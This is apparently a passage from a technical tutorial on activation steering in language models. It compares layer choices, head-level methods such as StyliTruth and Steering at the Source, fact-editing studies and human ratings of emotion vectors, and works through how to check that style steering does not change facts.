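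Attention provides another reason. When a model writes a reply with a vector added at layer 18, the attention blocks in layers 19 to 27 can read the steered activations at all earlier positions, so the vector added at each position can influence the rest of the reply. No attention blocks follow layer 27, so adding the vector there affects only the choice of the current token, and can influence later tokens only through that choice.

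The token positions that receive the vector can also lose their influence on the output in later layers. *Line of Sight* (2025) added vectors at the image tokens of a vision-language model and found less effect at deeper layers. Setting all the image activations to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's answers, so coherence no longer depended on them by that point. Similarly, steering only the customer's message could work best at an earlier layer than steering every token of the reply.

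In some models, steering at later layers loses only a small part of the effect. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied sentiment in a diffusion language model. Reversing the direction of steering changed the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points at layers 5 to 7 and by 59.8 at layers 9 to 11. Probes performed best at layers 8 to 11, so choosing layers by probe performance would still have kept about 80% of the effect.

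### A formula for the best layer

Wang and colleagues propose that steering works best where probes can read the emotion well and enough layers remain to act on it:

effect(ℓ) ∝ max(0, probe accuracy(ℓ) − θ) × max(0, L − ℓ − τ)

Here L is the last layer, θ is the lowest useful probe accuracy and τ is the number of final layers in which steering has no effect. Suppose L is 27 and probe accuracy is 0.60 at layer 10, 0.80 at layer 15 and 0.85 at layer 20. With θ = 0.5 and τ = 0, the products are 1.7, 3.6 and 2.45, so the formula gives layer 15. With θ = 0.78, the products are 0, 0.24 and 0.49, so it gives layer 20.

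The formula's successes are less impressive because Wang and colleagues searched for the best θ and τ separately in each model, which gave them two adjustable numbers to match one peak. The formula matched Qwen's peak at layer 20 and predicted layer 16 for Phi-4, where the peak was layer 15. For Phi-4 they used τ = 14, which implies no effect from layer 17 onward, yet two of the four layers they steered together in that model were 20 and 24.

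In MiniCPM, the formula predicted layer 10, nine layers before the measured peak. No values of θ and τ could have fixed this. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 10, and the number of remaining layers falls with depth, so the product can't be larger at any later layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that some other property of the model determines where steering starts to work. Even in the other models, the formula can't yet replace a sweep, because setting θ and τ requires the sweep's results.

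### A speech study with mixed results

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) compared probes and steering in three speech recognisers (Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2) that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They tried to reduce the errors by moving a group's activations toward those of a group with fewer errors, and measured the word error rate, which is the number of transcription errors divided by the number of words spoken.

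For the speaker's sex or gender in Whisper, probe accuracy did not help to choose a steering layer. Probes did best at layer 9 and difference-of-means steering at layer 23, and the rank correlation between their results across layers was 0.004. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, with probes doing best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. In another set of recordings, steering HuBERT on age with the probe's direction gave a correlation of 0.51.

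Probes had helped with age, the attribute they predicted less accurately. The best probes scored 0.94 for sex or gender in Whisper but only 0.375 for five age groups in HuBERT, where guessing gives about 0.20. One possible reason is that steering had more room to reduce errors for age. In Whisper, the error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, and the steering effects that held up in repeat runs were about 0.2 points, so the ranking of the layers may be mostly noise. In HuBERT, the error rates for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.9 points, although steering reduced the teenagers' error rate by only 0.44 points.

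All the improvements in the study were small, even where probes predicted the best layer. Bourrel and colleagues repeated 22 settings chosen after exploratory sweeps, and in nine of them the 95% interval for the change in errors lay entirely below zero. The largest reduction was 0.68 points, for 36 clips of Spanish speakers.

### When the effect fades

In one of these experiments, Bourrel and colleagues steered men's voices toward women's at layer 4 of Wav2Vec2. A probe at layer 5 then classified 99.87% of the clips as female, up from 8.09% without steering. At the last layer, the share was 40.56%, compared with 39.67% without steering. The probe there was already poor at recognising these clips as male, so it may have missed some remaining effect. But the error rate rose slightly, so the change that looked nearly complete at layer 5 had no benefit.

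An effect can also last through the later layers without improving the output much. In Whisper, a similar intervention raised the share from 5.52% to 99.87% at the next layer, and it was still 96.53% at the last, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points. A probe on later layers can therefore show that an effect has faded, but it can't replace scoring the output.

Whether a steering effect fades can depend on how the vector is computed. In *Stories in Space*, where a model rated the emotions in short stories, the effect of steering at a single layer faded when the vector came from probe weights, but difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer. Probe weights favour dimensions with little scatter, so adding them can flip a probe's output without making the activation resemble those of happier stories. Later layers may then respond very little.

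Shih and colleagues found that intervening at a single layer can have little effect. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, but shuffled the answers. They then replaced the activation at the prompt's final token with the one from the unshuffled prompt. Doing this at one layer achieved less than 2% of the gain from doing it at that layer and all later ones, plausibly because the later layers attend to the shuffled examples again and overwrite the correction. Similarly, if a model is steered toward formality at only one layer, later layers could attend to an informal customer message and make the reply less formal again.

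A very large vector could overcome this. Shih and colleagues steered at a single layer with vectors many times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. A vector 77 times as long in Qwen achieved 54% of the gain from replacing the activation at all the remaining layers, and one 26 times as long in Llama achieved 82%. Vectors scaled to the typical difference did almost nothing. So a sweep with small strengths could wrongly rule out a layer, while one with large strengths could pick a layer that works only with unnaturally large vectors.

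A modest change at a single layer can have a lasting effect if the model uses that exact value again. Shih and colleagues trained models to write down the current state after each move in an abstract puzzle. When they edited the activation of one written state at layer 12, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another. With random edits, it did so in about 2% of cases.

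### Steering a block of layers

Steering at several neighbouring layers restores the shift after each layer that might weaken it, but it can easily add too much. Suppose formal and informal messages differ by 4 units on average at layer 10, and the next three layers pass this difference on unchanged. The difference-of-means vector is then 4 units long at each of the four layers, and adding it at all of them moves a message 16 units. Adding a quarter of the vector at each layer brings the total back to 4 units.

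Steering at two layers together can help or hurt. Wang and colleagues tested 12 pairs of layers in Qwen. For joy, 8 pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their layers' separate effects, and for anger, 7 did. For sadness, 6 pairs did worse than the best single layer. Where a pair did better, steering more strongly at one layer might have worked equally well, because the effect of steering may not grow in proportion to its strength.

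Whether it helps to steer at more layers also depends on the model. *First-Order Steering* (2026) steered three models toward behaviours such as using analogies, bullet points or sophisticated language, which are closer to style than most steering targets. Steering at all layers instead of one raised the average success rate from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in Mistral.

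*CircuitSteer* (2026) suggests that the vectors at different layers need to fit together. Its method uses sparse autoencoders to find related features in several layers and aligns their directions. Steering more layers this way increased the effect and left the model's text about as predictable as before. Ordinary steering vectors at the same layers produced no gain and badly damaged the text.

For the parcel messages, it makes sense to steer at each layer separately first, then test a block of layers around the best one. The total steering strength should be about the same in both tests, or the block may do better only because the steering is stronger.

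### An earlier warning from fact editing

The assumption that one should intervene where a model represents something had already failed in work on editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one feed-forward block. ROME's developers had chosen the layer by causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt's subject and then restores activations to find where this brings back the right answer.

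Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing located each fact. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

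ROME's high success rate may explain part of this. It averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. With other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much more remained unexplained, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the model had to give the right answer to a prompt with a corrupted subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

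They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues later found backup paths for about 80% of facts, which is consistent with this.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) later showed that tracing can be unstable even for one fact. Depending on the wording of the prompt, tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20. Because its result can shift by eight layers when the wording changes, tracing can hardly predict the best layer for an edit, even if such a layer exists.

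*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with editing success across the layers of two models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked well over a much wider range of layers. These correlations concern the general profile of a model, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could find a better layer for each fact. Tracing could therefore help identify which layers are generally good to edit, even if it doesn't help choose a layer for each fact.

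*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the problem arises because tracing often picks out the parts of a model that extract an answer instead of the earlier parts that look up the fact, and that edits to the extracting parts are less robust. Its analysis of the weights supports this account of tracing. This analysis can't show that targeting the lookup parts works better, because that method selects those parts by definition, as the paper acknowledges.

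## Changing the style while keeping the facts

Scoring a layer sweep only for formality and fluency can lead to choosing a layer where steering changes facts, such as turning 48213 into 48231. The facts in the replies need to be checked separately, both when comparing layers and when evaluating methods meant to preserve content. Two such methods steer a few attention heads instead of adding a vector computed from the whole residual stream.

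### Counting the facts that change

The basic measure is a paired comparison. Ask the model the same n questions with and without the style vector, then count the answers that go from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c):

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

Both b and c are worth reporting, along with their difference. If steering breaks 15 answers and repairs 15 others, accuracy stays the same although 30 answers changed.

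Each kind of fact needs its own questions. A list of accepted answers can be used to check a reply about which country Rotterdam is in. For longer replies, a person or model can split the text into claims and mark each one as kept, contradicted, missing or new. "Not before Friday" rewritten as "on Friday" counts as contradicted. Replacing entities with placeholders and restoring them afterwards would protect the order number, but only in replies that keep its placeholder.

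Some common scores miss such errors. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) measures how well a steered reply keeps its meaning by taking the cosine between its embedding and that of the ordinary reply. Two replies that differ only in two swapped digits would have nearly the same embedding. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, can also stay high when the model's free text is bad. In *Steering at the Source*, MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5% for five of six personas, even at strengths that made the free text incoherent. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so there is hardly any text for steering to disturb.

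A truth score should also penalise evasion, because "I have no comment" is never false. Shen and colleagues count an answer only if GPT-4o judges it both correct and helpful.

Finally, methods should be compared when they produce similar amounts of the target style. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, LM-Steer kept 59.7% of answers correct and helpful, far more than most other methods. But only 7.5% of its answers were in the target style, so it had barely steered the model.

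### How StyliTruth works

StyliTruth steers toward a style and toward true answers at the same time. For the style, it uses pairs of answers with the same meaning, one ordinary and one in the target style. There are 3,998 pairs for Shakespearean English and 4,089 for the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel. For truth, it uses 2,312 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The method has four steps:

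1. Train two linear probes on the output of every attention head, one for style and one for truth. Select the heads where each probe is most accurate. Some heads make both lists.
2. In each selected head, compute the difference between the two activations of every pair, and keep the K directions that account for most of these differences. They form the head's style or truth subspace.
3. In heads on both lists, remove from the truth differences everything that lies in the style subspace, then compute the truth directions from the remainder.
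4. While the model writes, add the style and truth directions with a strength that depends on the current token.

Step 3 deals with the overlap that Shen and colleagues found between style and truth directions in heads sensitive to both. The absolute cosine between the two directions was higher in these heads than in others (p = 0.01, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations). In the other heads, it was no higher than between style and truth directions taken from different heads.

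They call this overlap a primary cause of the loss of truthfulness, but the cosines only show that the overlap exists. A direct test would be to steer style only in heads that are not on the truth list. If truthfulness still fell by as much, the overlap could not be the main cause.

### What the orthogonal step protects

Suppose that in one head the style direction is (1, 0) and the truth direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 units of style moves the activation to (5, 0), which is 3 units away from truth. There are two ways to make up for this:

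- Adding 3 units of the original truth direction gives (3.2, 2.4). This restores the position along the truth direction, but the style falls from 5 to 3.2.
- StyliTruth first removes the style part of the truth direction, which leaves (0, 1). Adding 3.75 units of this gives (5, 3.75), which restores the position along the original truth direction and keeps all 5 units of style.

The orthogonal step stops the truth correction from weakening the style. But the style vector stays the same and still pushes the activation away from truth, so the truth vector must be strong enough to compensate.

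Shen and colleagues also plot ordinary and stylised answers in the truth subspace. The two groups lie apart before the orthogonal step and largely overlap after it. The overlap is expected because the new truth subspace leaves out the main directions in which the two groups differ. It therefore isn't separate evidence that the model treats style and truth independently.

The orthogonal step may also discard a lot of information about truth. Shen and colleagues estimate the loss as K/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and call it negligible because K is much smaller than d. But each head of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, their main model, outputs 128 numbers, and the best K was 64, so their formula gives a loss of half. The formula also assumes that information about truth doesn't tend to lie in the style subspace more than elsewhere, whereas the method targets heads where the two overlap.

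### A different push for each token

The strength along each style direction v is

λ = γ × (σ / d) × (ā − a) · v

Here a is the head's current activation, ā is its average on stylised answers, σ is the size of the style differences along v, and γ is a setting the user chooses. A token already as stylised as this average gets no steering.

For example, suppose the average stylised answer lies at 5 along v, and γσ/d is 0.5. A token at 1 moves to 3, a token at 5 stays at 5, and a token at 7 moves to 6.

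This avoids pushing some tokens too far, but it also moves different tokens closer together. The tokens at 1 and 7 were 6 apart and are now 3 apart. If v also carries content, the same step shrinks the difference in content between tokens. Blending activations toward abstract syllogisms carried a similar risk.

### How much truth survived

The table shows results for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. CAA adds a difference-of-means vector, ITI steers heads chosen by probes, Vector Prompt turns a prompt into a steering vector, and DRESS steers within style subspaces with adaptive strengths. "Good answers" are both correct and helpful.

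| Method | Chinese novel: in style | Chinese novel: good answers | Shakespeare: in style | Shakespeare: good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 7.5% | 59.7% | 38.8% | 23.6% |
| Vector Prompt | 98.8% | 22.2% | 98.8% | 8.3% |
| CAA | 96.3% | 29.2% | 81.3% | 13.9% |
| ITI | 97.5% | 9.7% | 98.8% | 19.4% |
| DRESS | 98.8% | 30.6% | 97.5% | 33.3% |
| StyliTruth | 91.3% | 50.0% | 97.5% | 38.9% |

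In the Chinese test, the run with K = 0 adds no directions, so it shows how the model performs without steering. It gave 68.1% good answers. StyliTruth lost 18 points from that baseline, and DRESS lost 37.5. StyliTruth improves on DRESS, but its loss doesn't match the claim that it keeps truthfulness intact.

Most of the truth scores are multiples of 1/72, so the test probably had only 72 questions. In that case, StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in the Shakespeare test is 28 good answers against 24, which could easily be chance. Its lead in the Chinese test, 36 against 22, is more convincing. The standards also differ, because GPT-4o judges whether an answer is correct under the English prompt but whether it is correct to some extent under the Chinese one.

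Shen and colleagues combine style and truth in one score. They multiply the share of answers in the target style by embedding similarity and fluency, then take the harmonic mean of that product and the share of good answers. StyliTruth had the highest combined score in both styles on all four models they tested. One baseline row may be wrong, because CAA's results for two different models in the Chinese test are identical to four decimals.

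Their ablations, also in the Chinese test, show which parts of the method mattered:

| Version | Style score | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.155 | 50.0% |
| Without the orthogonal step | 0.110 | 31.9% |
| Same strength for every token | 0.108 | 29.2% |
| Style steering first | 0.123 | 33.1% |
| Truth steering in a second pass | 0.016 | 34.7% |

The paper reports 20.2% for the version with a constant strength, but this is probably a misprint for 29.2%, which fits that version's combined score. If so, the token-level strengths mattered about as much as the orthogonal step. Correcting the answers in a second pass hardly improved their truthfulness and removed nearly all the style.

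Truth scores stayed between 48.6% and 50.0% for values of K from 16 to 96. Steering more heads made both style and truth worse, which suggests that a short list of heads is better than a long one.

The truth vector and the test questions both come from TruthfulQA. Even if no question appears in both sets, the vector may work best against the kind of misconception that this benchmark contains. It doesn't always prevent those misconceptions, though. In one of the five English examples presented as successes, the StyliTruth output includes the claim that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat, which is a well-known misconception. None of the tests covers details from the prompt, so it is unknown whether StyliTruth would preserve something like an order number.

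### Three heads for six personas

*Steering at the Source* looks for the attention heads that produce a persona and steers only those. It covers six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist character). For each, the researchers asked 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair called for the persona and the other for neutral answers. A persona vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt.

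To locate the heads, they computed these vectors separately for each attention and feed-forward block's output. Adding a block's own vector to its output had a large effect only in the attention blocks of the layers where the persona vector changes direction. These are layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. The one exception was hallucination in Qwen, where the effect occurred at layer 19.

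They then split each attention block's persona vector into the parts written by its heads. If δᵢ is the persona difference in head i's output, and Wᵢ is the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream, the head's contribution is

sᵢ = (δᵢWᵢ) · (sum of δⱼWⱼ over all heads j)

Suppose three heads write (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, −1), which sum to (4, 0). Each head's contribution is the dot product of its vector with this sum, which gives 12, 8 and −4. The third head's negative score means that it weakens the persona.

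Three heads in each model had high scores for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen's layer 20, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14. The paper calls them Style Modulation Heads. Qwen has 28 heads per layer and Llama has 32, so the numbering must start from 1, not 0.

The researchers also asked for a persona in the system prompt while setting the output of high-scoring heads to zero. Zeroing these heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 of Qwen made the persona much weaker, while zeroing random heads did not. Because the test zeroed heads in all three layers, the three heads in layer 20 may not account for the whole persona.

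These scores have the same length problem as the layer comparisons. The steering vectors were not scaled to a common length, so a head with a large persona difference gets a large push as well as a high score. This may explain some of the agreement between a head's score and the effect of steering it.

### Persona, coherence and facts

To compare steering sites, the researchers varied the strength at each one and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the replies for persona and coherence, both out of 100. The table shows the highest average persona score at each site with coherence at 80 or above.

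| What receives the vector | Qwen, made more humorous | Llama, made to hallucinate |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after the attention block | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |
| Three heads and the heads working against them | 41.1 | 25.9 |

The 12 comparisons for each model covered strengthening and suppressing each of the six personas. Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of them in Qwen and nine in Llama. Steering the residual stream after attention worked best for the other three in Llama, which were strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

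*Steering at the Source* describes the heads as having little influence on factual content, because coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable when the researchers removed the heads. But this only shows that the model can answer exam questions without them. Amplifying their output could still interfere with other parts of the model that handle facts.

In tests of suppressing a persona or making the model humorous, passionate or defeatist, steering the heads did the least damage to MMLU scores and instruction following. In tests of making the model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate, steering the residual stream sometimes did less damage.

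The personas also include content. One humour prompt tells the model to "amuse the user rather than just provide information". A vector built from replies to it may therefore make the model leave out facts as well as add jokes. To make parcel messages humorous without losing the delivery day, the prompts should ask for the same information in both versions.

### A better component, or a better vector?

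*Steering at the Source* attributes the loss of coherence to steering in the residual stream, where every layer's output mixes. But steering heads also changes the residual stream. If someone adds αδᵢ to the output of each of three heads, the stream receives one extra vector:

u = α(δ₁W₁ + δ₂W₂ + δ₃W₃)

Adding u to the residual stream after the attention block would give exactly the same output, so the advantage of the three heads must come from the vector they produce. A difference of means taken from the whole residual stream includes everything that earlier layers wrote about the system prompt, while u contains only the differences in those three heads.

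The same reasoning applies to two other rows in the table. Adding a vector to the attention output is the same as adding it to the residual stream just after attention, so the scores of 36.3 and 56.3 for hallucination in Llama must come from different vectors or strengths.

Choosing heads filters a steering vector. In the humour test on Qwen, this filtering doubled the score from 29.6 to 60.7 without a search over layers or a change in where the vector entered the residual stream. The experiments don't show whether choosing heads matters more than choosing a layer, because the test of different layers used one fixed strength and did not require coherent text. The two choices also aren't independent, since picking heads also picks their layer.

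Shen and colleagues found that style was less concentrated. Their probes detected it in heads throughout the model, with no layer clearly ahead, but worked best for truth on heads in the middle layers. In *Steering at the Source*, two larger models also had style heads in several layers: Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Having three style heads in a single layer may therefore be a feature of the two smaller models.

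For the parcel messages, it would take little compute to compare two formality vectors at each candidate layer, one computed from the residual stream and one from the highest-scoring heads. If the head-based vector gives equally formal replies with fewer wrong order numbers, filtering the vector has helped. If both vectors cause the same errors, moving to another layer is the better next step.

### Perpendicular vectors after later layers

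StyliTruth makes its style and truth directions perpendicular within a head, but they may stop being perpendicular as soon as the head's output matrix maps them into the residual stream. For example, if the style direction is (1, 0), the truth direction is (0, 1), and the matrix maps them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71. A method could avoid this by applying the matrix before making the directions perpendicular.

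The next block then divides the residual stream by its length, apart from some fixed scaling. If an activation has length 5 and a fact accounts for 4 units along one direction, the fact's normalised value is 0.8. Adding a perpendicular style vector of length 12 increases the total length to 13 and reduces the fact's value to 0.31. A style vector this large is unusual. One with 12% of the activation's length would only reduce the value from 0.8 to 0.794.

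The nonlinear part of a feed-forward block can mix style and facts even when the added vector is small compared with the whole activation. Suppose one unit supports the answer "Friday" and computes

output = max(0, f − s)

where f is the position along the Friday direction and s is the position along the formality direction. With f = 1 and s = 0, the output is 1. Adding one unit of formality leaves f unchanged but reduces the output to 0. The two directions were perpendicular, yet the model has lost this unit's support for Friday. In attention, a style vector could similarly shift weight from one order number to another.

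How often this happens in real models has to be measured. In *Steering at the Source*, the persona vector kept nearly the same direction from the identified layer to the end of the model. This suggests that later layers pass the persona on without changing it much, but it doesn't show what they do to facts. StyliTruth's final answers are better evidence because they come after all the later layers. The full method gave more good answers than the version without the orthogonal step, so separation within the heads helped, but it wasn't enough to close the gap with the unsteered model.

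A direct test for the mixing is to run the same message with and without the style vector at layer 14 and record how much a fact probe's score changes at each later layer. If the score doesn't change at layer 15 but does at layer 19, the blocks in between have turned a change of style into a change in how the model represents the fact. The final replies still need checking for factual changes.

### What 190 readers noticed

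Automatic scores also don't measure whether people notice the style. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested this with emotions. They built difference-of-means vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them at the same strength to every layer of a Llama-3-8B variant.

The researchers recruited 227 people and excluded 37 who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast. Each of the remaining 190 read 48 replies to a single prompt, covering six emotions at eight strengths. Ten people rated each reply from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for how easy it was to understand.

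The table gives the average ratings for three emotions. "Felt" is the intensity of the target emotion, and "clear" is how easy the text was to understand.

| Strength | Anger: felt | Anger: clear | Disgust: felt | Disgust: clear | Fear: felt | Fear: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 5.90 | 0.78 | 5.86 | 1.35 | 5.78 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 5.79 | 1.32 | 5.87 | 2.29 | 5.84 |
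| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 | 5.58 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 3.36 | 5.00 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

The joy rating rose from 2.57 without steering to a peak of 4.63 at a steering strength of 0.30, and the sadness rating rose from 1.35 to 3.68. Texts steered toward these two emotions became only slightly harder to understand at the highest strengths. Steering toward surprise lowered its rating from 1.47 to 1.18.

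Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, where the text is still almost as clear as without steering. But at that strength, disgust and fear have gained only about a third of their full increase. For fear, 0.25 looks like a better compromise, since the emotion feels almost twice as intense as at 0.15 and the text loses only 0.47 points of clarity. Steering toward disgust at the same strength lowers clarity by more than a point. These values apply only to steering every layer at once, so steering a single layer would need its own value.

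### People and classifiers

An automatic emotion classifier mostly agreed with the readers. For each emotion, Diallo and colleagues correlated its average score with the average human rating across the eight strengths:

| Emotion | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 0.971 |
| Joy | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 0.157 |

The average correlation is 0.776. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement about quality, but the correlations concern the intensity of emotion. Each is also based on only eight averages per emotion, and any two scores that rise steadily with steering strength will correlate well. The correlations are good evidence that a classifier can track the general effect of steering, but weaker evidence that it can score a single reply accurately.

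Individual readers were not very consistent either. Excluding surprise, one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect consistency. Averaging ten people's ratings raised this to 0.71 to 0.87. One person who checks a formality sweep by reading the replies could therefore rank the layers quite differently from another.

A sweep judged only by the classifier's anger score might reject a layer that produces text people find angry. As steering toward anger got stronger, that score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while the classifier's disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Readers noticed more disgust too, but they still rated anger higher.

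The study did not check facts. Its clarity ratings can't replace that check, because a clear sentence can contain the wrong order number. Most of the prompts asked for stories, opinions or descriptions, which have few facts to check. One exception was a request to summarise *The Lord of the Rings*, which would have made a useful test.

The published examples suggest that the content changed along with the emotion. Without steering, the model describes a typical 1980s family that eats spaghetti and watches television together. With steering toward anger at 0.2, the family can't afford a washing machine or new clothes for the children. With steering toward sadness at 0.35, the father works long hours in a factory for little pay. Diallo and colleagues define style as changing how something is said while the facts stay the same, but these replies describe different families. The added details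 can't be called false, because the prompt left them open.

### Choosing between three layers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a sweep of the parcel assistant leaves three candidate layers. A classifier rates the formality of the replies from 0 to 1, and the assistant answers 200 factual questions with and without steering. The operator will accept an accuracy loss of up to 3 percentage points.

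| Layer | Gain in formality | Loss on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 1 point |
| 14 | 0.40 | 2 points |
| 20 | 0.45 | 7 points |

Layer 20 has the highest gain, and layer 8 has the smallest loss. Steering at layer 8 hardly changes the style, so it isn't useful even if it is safe. Layer 14 has most of layer 20's gain and is the only useful layer whose measured loss is within the limit.

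With 200 questions, though, a loss of 2 points is a difference of only four answers. The uncertainty depends on how many answers changed in each direction. An approximate 95% interval is

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Steering at layer 20 turned 18 answers wrong and 4 right, a net change of −14/200, or −7 points, with an interval from about −11.5 to −2.5. It almost certainly reduced accuracy. A loss of less than 3 points would be acceptable, but most of the interval lies beyond that limit, so there is little reason to choose this layer.

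At layer 14, 10 answers turned wrong and 6 turned right. The change is −2 points, with an interval from about −5.9 to +1.9, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of almost twice the limit to a small improvement. Layer 14 is the preferred layer, but the test hasn't yet shown that it is safe. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to show safety, because a test with very few questions would nearly always produce one.

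To show that the loss is below 3 points, the whole interval has to lie above −3. If 5% of answers still turn wrong and 3% still turn right, this takes about 3,100 questions. But a new sample might show a loss slightly above or below 2 points, so if the true loss is 2 points, 3,100 questions give about an even chance of passing. An 80% chance takes about 6,200.

Testing that many questions is practical for order numbers, because a script can fill a few hundred message templates with new numbers and check the replies automatically. However, replies from the same template will tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than replies to independent questions. Recalled facts and the truth of longer statements take more work to check.

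The results should also be reported separately for each kind of fact. Suppose 50 of the 200 questions are about order numbers, and the net loss of four answers at layer 14 comes entirely from those 50. Accuracy then falls by 2 points overall but by 8 points on order numbers, and layer 14 would fail the test that matters most to the customer.
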